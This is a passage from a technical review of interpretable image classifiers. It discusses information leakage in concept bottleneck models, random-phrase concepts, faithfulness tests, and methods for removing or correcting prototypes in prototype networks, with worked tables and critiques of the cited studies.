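A red bill should give some information about the species, so the right-hand side is usually above zero. Leakage is the amount by which the left-hand side exceeds it. Parisini and colleagues divide this excess by *H*(*y*), the total uncertainty about the class, to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, and average it over the concepts. With the four centres, *I*(*c*; *y*) is 0 bits and *I*(*ĉ*; *y*) is 1 bit. Because *H*(*y*) is also 1 bit for two equally common classes, the leakage is 1, the maximum. A companion measure covers scores that contain too much information about *other concepts*, as when the score for "red bill" also shows whether the bird has webbed feet.

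They then looked for pairs of models that ordinary evaluation can't distinguish. The last column of the table comes from giving each model the true concept values instead of its own scores. It shows how many points the model's class accuracy then fell below that of a classifier trained on true concepts.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Points lost with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
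| Table of invented data | less leaky | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.0 |
| | leakier | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 |
| Simple flat shapes | less leaky | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.0 |
| | leakier | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 |
| Rendered 3D shapes | less leaky | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |
| | leakier | 100% | 100% | 67.4 |

The last pair is the clearest example. Both models predicted every concept and class correctly, but one lost two thirds of its accuracy when given the correct concepts in clean form, because its classifier had been using other information in the scores. The leakage measure distinguished the two models in all three pairs. Across eight datasets, including CUB and a set of skin images, its correlation with the accuracy points lost ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

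The measure examines one score at a time, so it can miss information that appears only when the classifier combines several. It also compares total amounts of information, so it can miss leakage when a network predicts a concept badly and loses an equal amount of legitimate information. Finally, it requires true concept labels, which post-hoc bottlenecks usually lack.

### A sum too simple for the task

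A linear layer can't express "happy with a sun or a dog but not both" if each concept is either yes or no, but it can if the concepts are scores between 0 and 1. The invented scores below are all on the correct side of 0.5.

| In the picture | Sun score | Dog score | Sum | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | no |
| Sun only | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | yes |
| Dog only | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | yes |
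| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | no |

The rule "happy if the sum is above 1.25" is right every time. A person who confirms each concept and repeats each addition still won't discover that the combination makes the children unhappy, because the concept network has already computed that part and encoded it in the difference between scores of 0.6 and 0.9.

Parisini and colleagues tested whether training produces such scores. They took three synthetic datasets in which a weighted sum of the concepts determined the class, then added terms that such a sum can't express. This lowered the accuracy of a linear layer trained on the true concepts from 100% to between 69% and 86%. They then trained concept bottleneck models jointly with a linear layer, at three values of λ for each dataset. Leakage was higher than without the added terms in 7 of the 9 model classes, and strong supervision of the concepts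 generally didn't make up for it.

Missing concepts have a similar effect. In one of Parisini's examples, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept covers. If the image contains any hint of spread, training can store that hint in the grade score. When the team removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 model classes.

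This puts two parts of Rudin's argument in conflict. If the prediction step is easy to follow but too simple for the task, joint training moves the missing complexity into the concept scores, where a visual check can't detect it.

It is less clear how often this happens outside synthetic data. On CUB, a linear layer classified every photograph correctly from the full set of true attributes, so its simplicity wasn't a problem there. After the team removed some attributes, accuracy from the remaining true ones was only 83.6%. Parisini and colleagues recommend training a linear classifier on the true concepts, and then more flexible classifiers, before building a model. If even the flexible classifiers do badly, the list of concepts is incomplete, and the team considers the task unsuitable for this kind of model unless more annotated concepts are available.

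### Why random phrases can replace concepts

With post-hoc bottlenecks, the names may not matter at all to what the classifier can compute. Suppose an image had the coordinates *a* and *b* in a two-dimensional latent space. Two meaningless phrases might give it the scores *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Half the sum of the scores is *a* and half their difference is *b*, so a classifier that receives the scores can compute anything it could have computed from the coordinates.

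The same algebra works in any number of dimensions. If *z* is the image's list of *d* features and each row of a matrix *P* holds one phrase, the concept scores are *s* = *Pz*. If *P* has *d* independent rows, a matrix *P*<sup>+</sup> recovers the features, *z* = *P*<sup>+</sup>*s*. A linear classifier with weights *W* on the features is then equal to one with weights *WP*<sup>+</sup> on the scores. Random phrases are almost always independent, so about *d* of them are enough. Far fewer are often enough, because real images fill only part of the latent space.

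Wang and Paschke tried this with random phrases from a dictionary. Their CLIP network has 512 dimensions, but 64 random phrases were enough for 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The table compares random phrases with concepts chosen for the task, using 60 phrases for CIFAR-10 and 400 for CUB. "Used" is the average number of concepts that count towards a class.

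| Model | CIFAR-10 | Used | CUB | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on all features | 94.6% | – | 71.7% | – |
| One linear layer, random phrases | 89.2% | 57 | 52.2% | 344 |
| One linear layer, chosen concepts (LaBo) | 90.9% | 58 | 65.1% | 358 |
| Tree, random phrases | 76.5% | 7 | 47.1% | 105 |
| Tree, chosen concepts | 91.6% | 7 | 65.7% | 109 |

On CIFAR-10, meaningful concepts improved the single linear layer's accuracy by less than 2 points, so that accuracy is almost no evidence that the concepts mean anything. On CUB, they improved it by 13 points. Telling 200 bird species apart takes finer information, which descriptions of birds supplied better than 400 random phrases did.

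Srivastava and colleagues responded in 2024 with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class. Researchers can then compare models at the same small NEC instead of letting each use its whole list. Sparse training with the elastic net lowers NEC. A class total that depends on only a few random scores can't draw on all 512 features, so accuracy should fall unless the concepts themselves are informative. Wang and Paschke saw this drop when they applied a stronger sparsity penalty to a linear layer on 60 random phrases.

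Their remedy is a tree that first separates broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, and then narrower ones, with a separate set of concepts at each branching. The single linear layer had used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to explain a cat, but in the tree those concepts belong to the vehicle branch. The two tree rows show the benefit on CIFAR-10, where replacing meaningful concepts with random ones caused a 15-point drop. On CUB, each species still used 109 concepts, too many for a person to go through.

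A small NEC limits how much information can leak but doesn't prevent leakage, since the odd-and-even model leaked with only two concepts. De Santis and colleagues also find that VLG-CBM still leaks, because the class of a training image influences which concepts it can be labelled with. The concept labels therefore contain information about the class, and a network that reproduces them perfectly will reproduce that information.

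### Testing whether the scores match their names

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tested the concept layer separately from the classifier. It used artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, in 36 classes defined by colour, texture and shape. Because the concepts define the classes, the correct rule for predicting a class from its concepts is known in advance. The study applied this rule to each model's concept scores and compared the result with that of the model's learned classifier. If the score for "striped" really measures stripes, both should classify the pictures well.

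| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, a quarter changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another image-text model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, as in VLG-CBM | 85% | 100% | 4% |

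The learned classifiers were almost perfect in every row. Anyone who looked only at class accuracy would have accepted all six models, including one whose scores were nearly useless for the correct rule (guessing would give about 3%). That model's concept accuracy of 85% is weak evidence that it recognises concepts, because most concepts are absent from any one picture and a detector that nearly always outputs "absent" gets a high score. Schmalwasser and colleagues did find that Grounding DINO rarely recognised these concepts.

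The row with random errors shows that the number of wrong labels matters less than their pattern. Errors unrelated to the picture's content cancel out. But if a labeller consistently marks a boat when it detects water, the concept layer learns to treat water as a boat. All three automatic labellers made systematic errors like this.

In the second row, the labels were true but the pictures came from elsewhere. The layer learned "striped" from abstract patterns, on which it was 98% accurate, and was then used to detect it on small objects. This is common, since many post-hoc bottlenecks learn their concepts from a separate collection of labelled images. The paper proposes a warning sign that requires no concept labels for the new task. It trains a simple classifier to tell the concept images from the task images, and the more easily the classifier succeeds, the less one should trust the concepts.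 In the paper's experiments, this measure correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy.

The automatic labellers were trained on photographs, which look unlike coloured shapes on a white background, so they may do better on birds. The test also measures unfaithfulness, where a score fails to measure its concept properly, rather than leakage, where a score measures its concept and something more. Schmalwasser and colleagues note that either can occur without the other. A person is more likely to notice unfaithfulness, because she will see "striped" next to a plain square.

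### Cleaner scores

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round every score to yes or no before the prediction step. Parisini and colleagues found practically no leakage in independently trained models with binary concepts. The final classifier in such a model learns only from true labels, so it can't learn to use the network's mistakes. Binary concepts also suit the person doing the check, because the model uses the same yes-or-no answers that she can give.

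Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one class consists of points whose concept is impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept is the best clue to the class. Accuracy there was 99.7% with raw scores and 51.9% with rounded ones. Their solution is to run the concept network many times with different neurons switched off at random, round each result, and use the share of yes votes as the score. This gave 95.2% accuracy on the ambiguous points and 50.2% on the odd-and-even task, where 50% is the right result. Averaging the scores without rounding them first brought back the leak, with 64.9% accuracy on the odd-and-even task.

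Other methods keep continuous scores and change the training. One adds an information penalty, a loss term that grows when a concept's representation contains more than its label requires. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) describes a layer that removes the correlations between the axes of the network's latent space and rotates them so that chosen axes line up with named concepts. This makes it harder for one concept's axis to duplicate another's, but an uncorrelated axis can still contain information about the class.

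Software can also show the person where a concept appears in an image. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this for skin lesions and chest x-rays. Their model, GenCBM, builds its concepts on the latent space of an image generator. To locate a concept, the software shifts the image's position in that space by increasing amounts in the concept's direction and generates a new picture each time. It then marks the pixels that are among the most changed in at least five of the new pictures. A doctor can see the marked region and what the image would look like with more or less of the concept.

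GenCBM predicted concepts about as well as the best earlier models. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed concepts and false alarms, was 63% for skin and 39% for x-rays, so its predicted concepts are often wrong on x-rays. Fang and colleagues support their claim of more precise regions with example pictures but no measurements, although the skin dataset includes regions marked by people. The regions also can't rule out leakage. They show which pixels change along with the concept, but the exact value of the concept's score may still depend on something else, as ProtoPNet's scores depended on JPEG compression.

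### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a fault. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" will have trouble recognising reptiles, and it will stay inaccurate if nothing else about the image can reach the prediction step. He considers such models impractical and proposes allowing what he calls benign leakage. One part of the representation should hold the concept and change when someone corrects it, and the rest should hold whatever else the task requires.

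His main example uses only 22 of CUB's concepts. An independently trained model without leakage reached 47.6%. A hybrid with 500 added unnamed values reached 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as well. To encourage the classifier to use the named concepts, the hybrid's training also penalised class errors made when those concepts were all set to their true values.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 shared by two non-leaky models with different random starts. Without the extra term, only 2.0 matched. He concludes that the hybrid uses concepts in much the same way as the non-leaky model, and asks why only one of them should count as interpretable.

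The hybrid's additional 26 points of accuracy must come from information that the 22 concepts don't contain. The five largest weights may be the same, but 500 smaller ones can together outweigh them, as they did in Wong's dense layers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse two kinds of explanation. Such a model can't explain what makes a bird a Brewer's sparrow, but a person can trace its prediction entirely to concepts she has checked, even when the prediction is wrong, which she can't do with the hybrid.

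His proposal is more convincing as an argument about where the extra information should go. In Parisini's leaky models, that information is inside the score for "red bill", and the person credits it to the bill. The hybrid moves much of it into 500 separate, unnamed values. A scoring sheet could list the points from each of the 22 named concepts and, in one more row, the total from the unnamed values. If the named scores carry no extra information, she would then know how much of the prediction she can't check.

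## Correcting a model by removing, replacing or overriding its concepts

A person who objects to a concept in a two-step model can remove it by setting its weights to zero, without changing the feature extraction step. The image affects the class scores only through the concept scores, so this removes the concept's contribution to every prediction. Refitting the remaining weights is quick because it is the same convex problem solved in the last stage of ProtoPNet's training. In an ordinary network, nobody would know which of the millions of parameters to change to remove a concept.

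Setting a concept's weight to zero removes its score from the prediction, but other scores may contain the same information. If another concept also scores slightly higher when the unwanted cue is in the picture, refitting may increase that concept's weight, because the cue still helps to predict the class in the training images. The model would then still use the cue, even though the person sees a cleaner list of concepts.

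### Striking out a prototype of printed text

The doctor who finds a prototype of text in a mammogram model is a simple example. In the invented numbers below, the model uses three prototypes per class, each with a weight of 1, to classify a breast mass as malignant or benign. One of the "malignant" prototypes shows text because many malignant training images had a printed label.

| Prototype | Counts towards | Score, benign mass with a label | Score, malignant mass without a label |
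|---|---|---|---|
| Spiky edge | malignant | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Irregular shape | malignant | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Printed text | malignant | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Smooth edge | benign | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Oval shape | benign | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Even density | benign | 1.0 | 1.5 |

With all six prototypes, the benign mass gets 6.5 points for malignant and 5.0 for benign, so the label causes a false alarm. Removing the text prototype lowers the malignant total to 2.5 and corrects the prediction. But it also lowers the malignant total for the malignant mass from 5.0 to 4.5, below its benign total of 4.7, so that mass is now misclassified as benign. The text prototype had been adding half a point even though that picture contains no text, because every prototype has a best match somewhere in each picture.

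Rudin and colleagues warn that removing prototypes leaves the classes with unequal numbers of them, which can bias the model towards the classes that have more. In this example, refitting solves the problem. If the weights of the two remaining malignant prototypes rise to 1.2, the malignant mass scores 5.4 for malignant and 4.7 for benign, and the benign mass scores 3.0 for malignant and 5.0 for benign, so both predictions are right. The alternative is to replace the bad prototype with a better one. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues considered it an open challenge to do this systematically without harming accuracy or retraining from scratch.

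### Three prototypes of gazelle habitat

Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues (2026), in *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification*, removed prototypes from a model that classifies gazelles as male or female in photographs taken by automatic cameras. Males have longer horns and heavier necks. The background can also indicate sex, because males and females appear at different places and times. The model has 96 prototypes, each a set of several patch vectors, on top of a frozen network. Most of the influential prototypes showed horns, necks or bodies, but three showed habitat.

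The team deleted those three and briefly retrained the model. They report that macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the two sexes, fell from 0.878 to 0.874. Their table is inconsistent, since it lists unchanged F1 scores for each sex and a slightly higher overall accuracy. Either way, the change was tiny, as a difference of 0.004 corresponds to about one of the 240 test photographs.

Boneh Shitrit and colleagues conclude that the model relies on anatomy rather than the animal's surroundings. The small drop is weak evidence for this, because the three prototypes were the least influential of those they displayed. The underlying network is a vision transformer, so the score for a neck may also partly reflect the vegetation behind it. However, the test photographs came from cameras the team hadn't used for training, so a cue found at only one site wouldn't have helped. A more direct test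 would put the same gazelles against different backgrounds.

### Marking the relevant part of the image

Deleting a prototype requires only a yes or no from the person. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) asked for much more detail by having a radiologist draw regions. They had first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on mammograms, which had high validation accuracy but used medically irrelevant parts of the images.

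*IAIA-BL* classifies the edge of a breast mass as smooth, indistinct or spiky. The team left out two other types of edge, which left 516 images. A radiologist marked the parts of the edge that mattered on 30 images. For the others, training used only the outline of the area containing the mass. An extra loss term penalises a prototype for matching anything outside the marked area, or anything in an image of another class.

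Barnett and colleagues measured the effect by calculating how many of the top 5% of pixels in each activation map were in the right place. The table also gives the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random image of a class above a random image from outside it (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking).

| | *IAIA-BL* | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the type of edge | 0.951 | 0.911 |
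| Top pixels inside the mass area | 94% | 51% |
| Top pixels inside the radiologist's marks | 41% | 24% |

An ordinary network reached an AUROC of 0.947, so the restriction didn't reduce accuracy. The regions may not account for all of the improvement over ProtoPNet, because *IAIA-BL* also averages the top 5% of the similarity scores in each grid instead of using only the highest. Barnett and colleagues say that this change alone improved performance dramatically.

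Barnett and colleagues started with five prototypes per class and pruned them to four, three and four. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.004, so the unequal numbers did little harm here. The malignancy score is a weighted sum of the three edge totals, with weights of −16 for smooth, −10 for indistinct and +6 for spiky. Its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network that could use the whole picture. They suspect that the ordinary network may infer the patient's age from the density of healthy tissue. If so, part of the 0.03 difference comes from giving up that cue.

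The 94% shows that the heat maps moved onto the mass, but the model's scores may still depend on the surrounding tissue. The penalty acts on the same enlarged activation map that the measure uses, and a grid cell over the mass can still depend on pixels far outside it. Testing whether the cue is gone would require altering the surrounding tissue and seeing whether the scores change.

### Labelling prototypes to forget or keep

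Drawing regions is slow, and a region drawn on one image doesn't apply to the next. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, ask the person to judge prototypes instead. A blue square added to photographs is irrelevant in all of them, so one label can replace many drawings.

ProtoPDebug shows the person each prototype on the five or ten training images it matches best. If a match looks wrong to her, the software cuts out the matched patch and adds it to a list of forbidden concepts. It adds especially good matches to a list of concepts to keep. It then trains the whole network further with two extra terms in the loss. One penalises the highest similarity between a class's prototypes and its forbidden patches, and the other rewards similarity to the patches on the keep list. The person checks the new prototypes and repeats the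 process until she finds nothing to reject. Unlike striking out a row, this retraining changes the features themselves, so it can in principle remove a cue from all the scores.

Bontempelli and colleagues tested five bird species, adding a coloured square to the training photographs of three species but to no test photographs. Three corrections, one per square, were enough for ProtoPDebug to match a ProtoPNet trained without squares. IAIA-BL didn't reach that level even with marked regions on every training image. The team kept the strength of IAIA-BL's penalty from the mammography study because other values gave inconsistent results, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

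The corrected model no longer used the squares, but it occasionally used the water behind the birds instead. The same thing happened in a second test, on five species with naturally misleading backgrounds. After the person rejected tree branches for one species, the next model used a chain. All the prototypes were acceptable after two rounds of corrections. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of prototype activation on the birds rose from 68% to 88%.

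The team also trained a model to detect COVID-19 in chest x-rays, using 250 positive and 7,390 negative images. The test images came from other collections, so clues specific to the training sources were unlikely to help. Over several rounds of correction, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54. This rise suggests that the model came to rely less on such clues, and it is better evidence of that than tidier heat maps would be. The final score is still poor. If it refers to the positive class, a program that labelled every test image positive would score 0.51.

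### Ratings that train a second model

In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) collect ratings from 1 to 5 for heat maps on bird photographs. Raters give a base score for how well the heat map overlaps with the bird, and can then add or subtract a point according to how characteristic the highlighted part is. The team converts the ratings into pairs in which one heat map is rated above the other, so 100 ratings can produce up to 4,950 comparisons. A reward model trained on these pairs to predict which heat map people would prefer ranked 90.1% of test pairs correctly.

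The method, R3, then changes a trained ProtoPNet in three steps. Reweighing pulls each poorly rated prototype towards its closest patches in the images where the reward is high. This helps prototypes that are partly right but hardly moves those that show background, because their closest patches in other photographs are also background, with low rewards. Reselection replaces these prototypes by drawing random patches from training images of the same species until one has a high enough average reward. This is the kind of replacement that Rudin and colleagues asked for, and it leaves each class with as many prototypes as before. Accuracy drops after these two steps, so the last step retrains the model with ProtoPNet's original loss.

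Li and colleagues report that R3 consistently improves both interpretability and accuracy. They propose the reward model as the measure of interpretability, but the same model guided the changes. The ratings are also based on where the heat map is, so a prototype that lands on a bird's head but responds to compression artefacts there would get a high rating and stay in the model. Retraining uses the original loss, which doesn't include the reward, so it could bring back some of the cues that the earlier steps removed.

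### Choosing among equally accurate models

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, want people to be able to correct a model without waiting for it to retrain. A Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is close to the lowest possible. This set is too large to compute for a ProtoPNet, so they freeze the network and the prototypes and consider only the weights of the last layer. They also let each prototype count only towards its own class, which cuts the memory needed by a factor of 40,000 for a model with 2,000 prototypes and 200 species.

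Near the best weights *w*\*, the loss of another set of weights *w* exceeds the minimum by approximately

½(*w* − *w*\*)<sup>T</sup>*H*(*w* − *w*\*)

where the matrix *H* describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights that keep this amount below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in as many dimensions as there are prototypes. Removing a prototype means looking only at points where its weight is zero. If the ellipsoid contains such points, the software picks a model from among them within seconds. If it contains none, the software reports that the prototype can't go without exceeding the limit.

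A case with two prototypes shows when a removal succeeds. Let both have a weight of 1, and let *r* measure how much their evidence overlaps, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). If the weights change by *u* and *v*, the extra loss in suitable units is

½(*u*² + 2*ruv* + *v*²)

Removing one prototype makes *u* equal to −1. The best response is to raise the other weight by *r*, which leaves an extra loss of ½(1 − *r*²). If *r* is 0.9, the other weight rises from 1 to 1.9 and the extra loss is 0.095. If *r* is 0, the other weight stays at 1 and the extra loss is 0.5. With a limit of 0.1 on the extra loss, the prototype can be removed only in the first case.

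The method can remove a prototype with little loss of performance when other prototypes can replace its evidence. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' examples, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415, which they note looks fairly different. The replacement could be legitimate, but if both prototypes depended on the same background, the model would still be relying on that background through prototype 415.

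Donnelly and colleagues tested the method with a bird model trained on photographs in which each of 100 species was marked with a square in a colour unique to that species. Of the model's 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly showed only squares. Participants recruited online were asked to find and remove such prototypes. They removed an average of 81 in about 34 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computing time. The table compares ways of carrying out the same removals, with accuracy measured on photographs without squares.

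| Method | Computing time | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rashomon set | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |
| Setting the weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 points |
| Setting them to zero and retraining the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |

ProtoPDebug's result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. Donnelly and colleagues checked the models of one participant who had found all 27 prototypes. The Rashomon model still had 7 prototypes centred mostly on squares, which the participant could have removed too, and the ProtoPDebug model had 21. The accuracy figures also show a limit of working with frozen features, since removing the squares from the sum didn't make the model better at recognising birds without squares. This is presumably because the network had learned its features with the squares present.

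The 31 participants were also selected for doing the task well. The team rejected the work of another 20 people who completed it, for finding too few of the 27 or removing more than two prototypes from photographs without squares. All of them knew what to look for, unlike a person inspecting a new model.

In a second test on photographs of skin lesions, the team judged that 10 of a model's 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software reported that the tenth, which seemed to show something irrelevant, couldn't be removed. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. Donnelly and colleagues present this as a useful warning against an unreasonable change. However, a misleading cue that is strong throughout a dataset would produce the same warning. Because the test images came from the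 same dataset, accuracy on them can't show whether the prototype represents a medical sign or a shortcut that would fail in another clinic.

### Finding the feature behind an error

Correction can also start from a single wrong prediction. In a sparse model, few features contribute to each class, so the software can try setting them to zero one at a time. Wong and colleagues found that setting just one feature to zero per image corrected over 30% of their sparse ImageNet model's errors.

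They then asked annotators whether that feature was visible in the misclassified image, without telling them the predicted or the correct class. For about 71% of the images, annotators said that the top feature of the wrongly predicted class was present, compared with 17% for a random feature. In 60% of cases, they thought it matched the image better than the top feature of the correct class. The concept behind an error is therefore often visible in the image, so a person correcting errors by eye has no reason to remove it unless she already knows the right answer.

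Wong and colleagues also searched for misleading features across whole classes. They showed annotators images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, and asked what pattern the images shared and whether it was part of the objects or their surroundings. Annotators could name a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one. The team checked some answers by editing photographs. Adding a chain-link fence made the model predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". These edits show that the model uses these cues, and repeating them after a correction would show whether it still uses them.

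Their clearest example of an incomplete correction is a classifier of toxic comments. An earlier version had treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and other researchers had trained a new version to remove this bias. Using a sparse last layer, Wong and colleagues found that the new version still relied on these words, but as evidence *against* toxicity. Adding "christianity" to toxic sentences that the sparse model had classified correctly changed its answer to non-toxic 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the standard version of the model.

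### Overriding a score for one image

With a concept bottleneck model, a person can also correct a concept's score without changing the model. If the score for "bone spur" is 0.9 and a radiologist sees no spur in the x-ray, she can change the score to 0, and the prediction step recalculates the grade. The correction applies only to that x-ray, and the model can make the same mistake on others, so she has to check every image.

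Overriding works only if the prediction step treats the corrected value as the person expects. In the example of the sun and the dog, the linear step gave the right answer for a picture with both only because the two scores of 0.6 added up to less than 1.25. If someone sees both in the picture and sets both scores to 1, the sum rises to 2 and the prediction becomes wrong, even though both changes are correct. A nonlinear step trained on true concept labels could learn the rule "one but not both" and would then give the right answer.

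This may help explain why Koh and colleagues found in 2020 that such corrections work less well when the prediction step is linear than when it is nonlinear. The result is awkward for the two-step argument, because the linear step is the one a person can follow.

The leakage test by Parisini and colleagues is an extreme version of overriding, since it replaced every score with the true value. Anyone who plans to override scores can run the same test on a small set of labelled images. If the predictions get worse even though the scores were already on the right side of 0.5, the prediction step has been relying on leakage.
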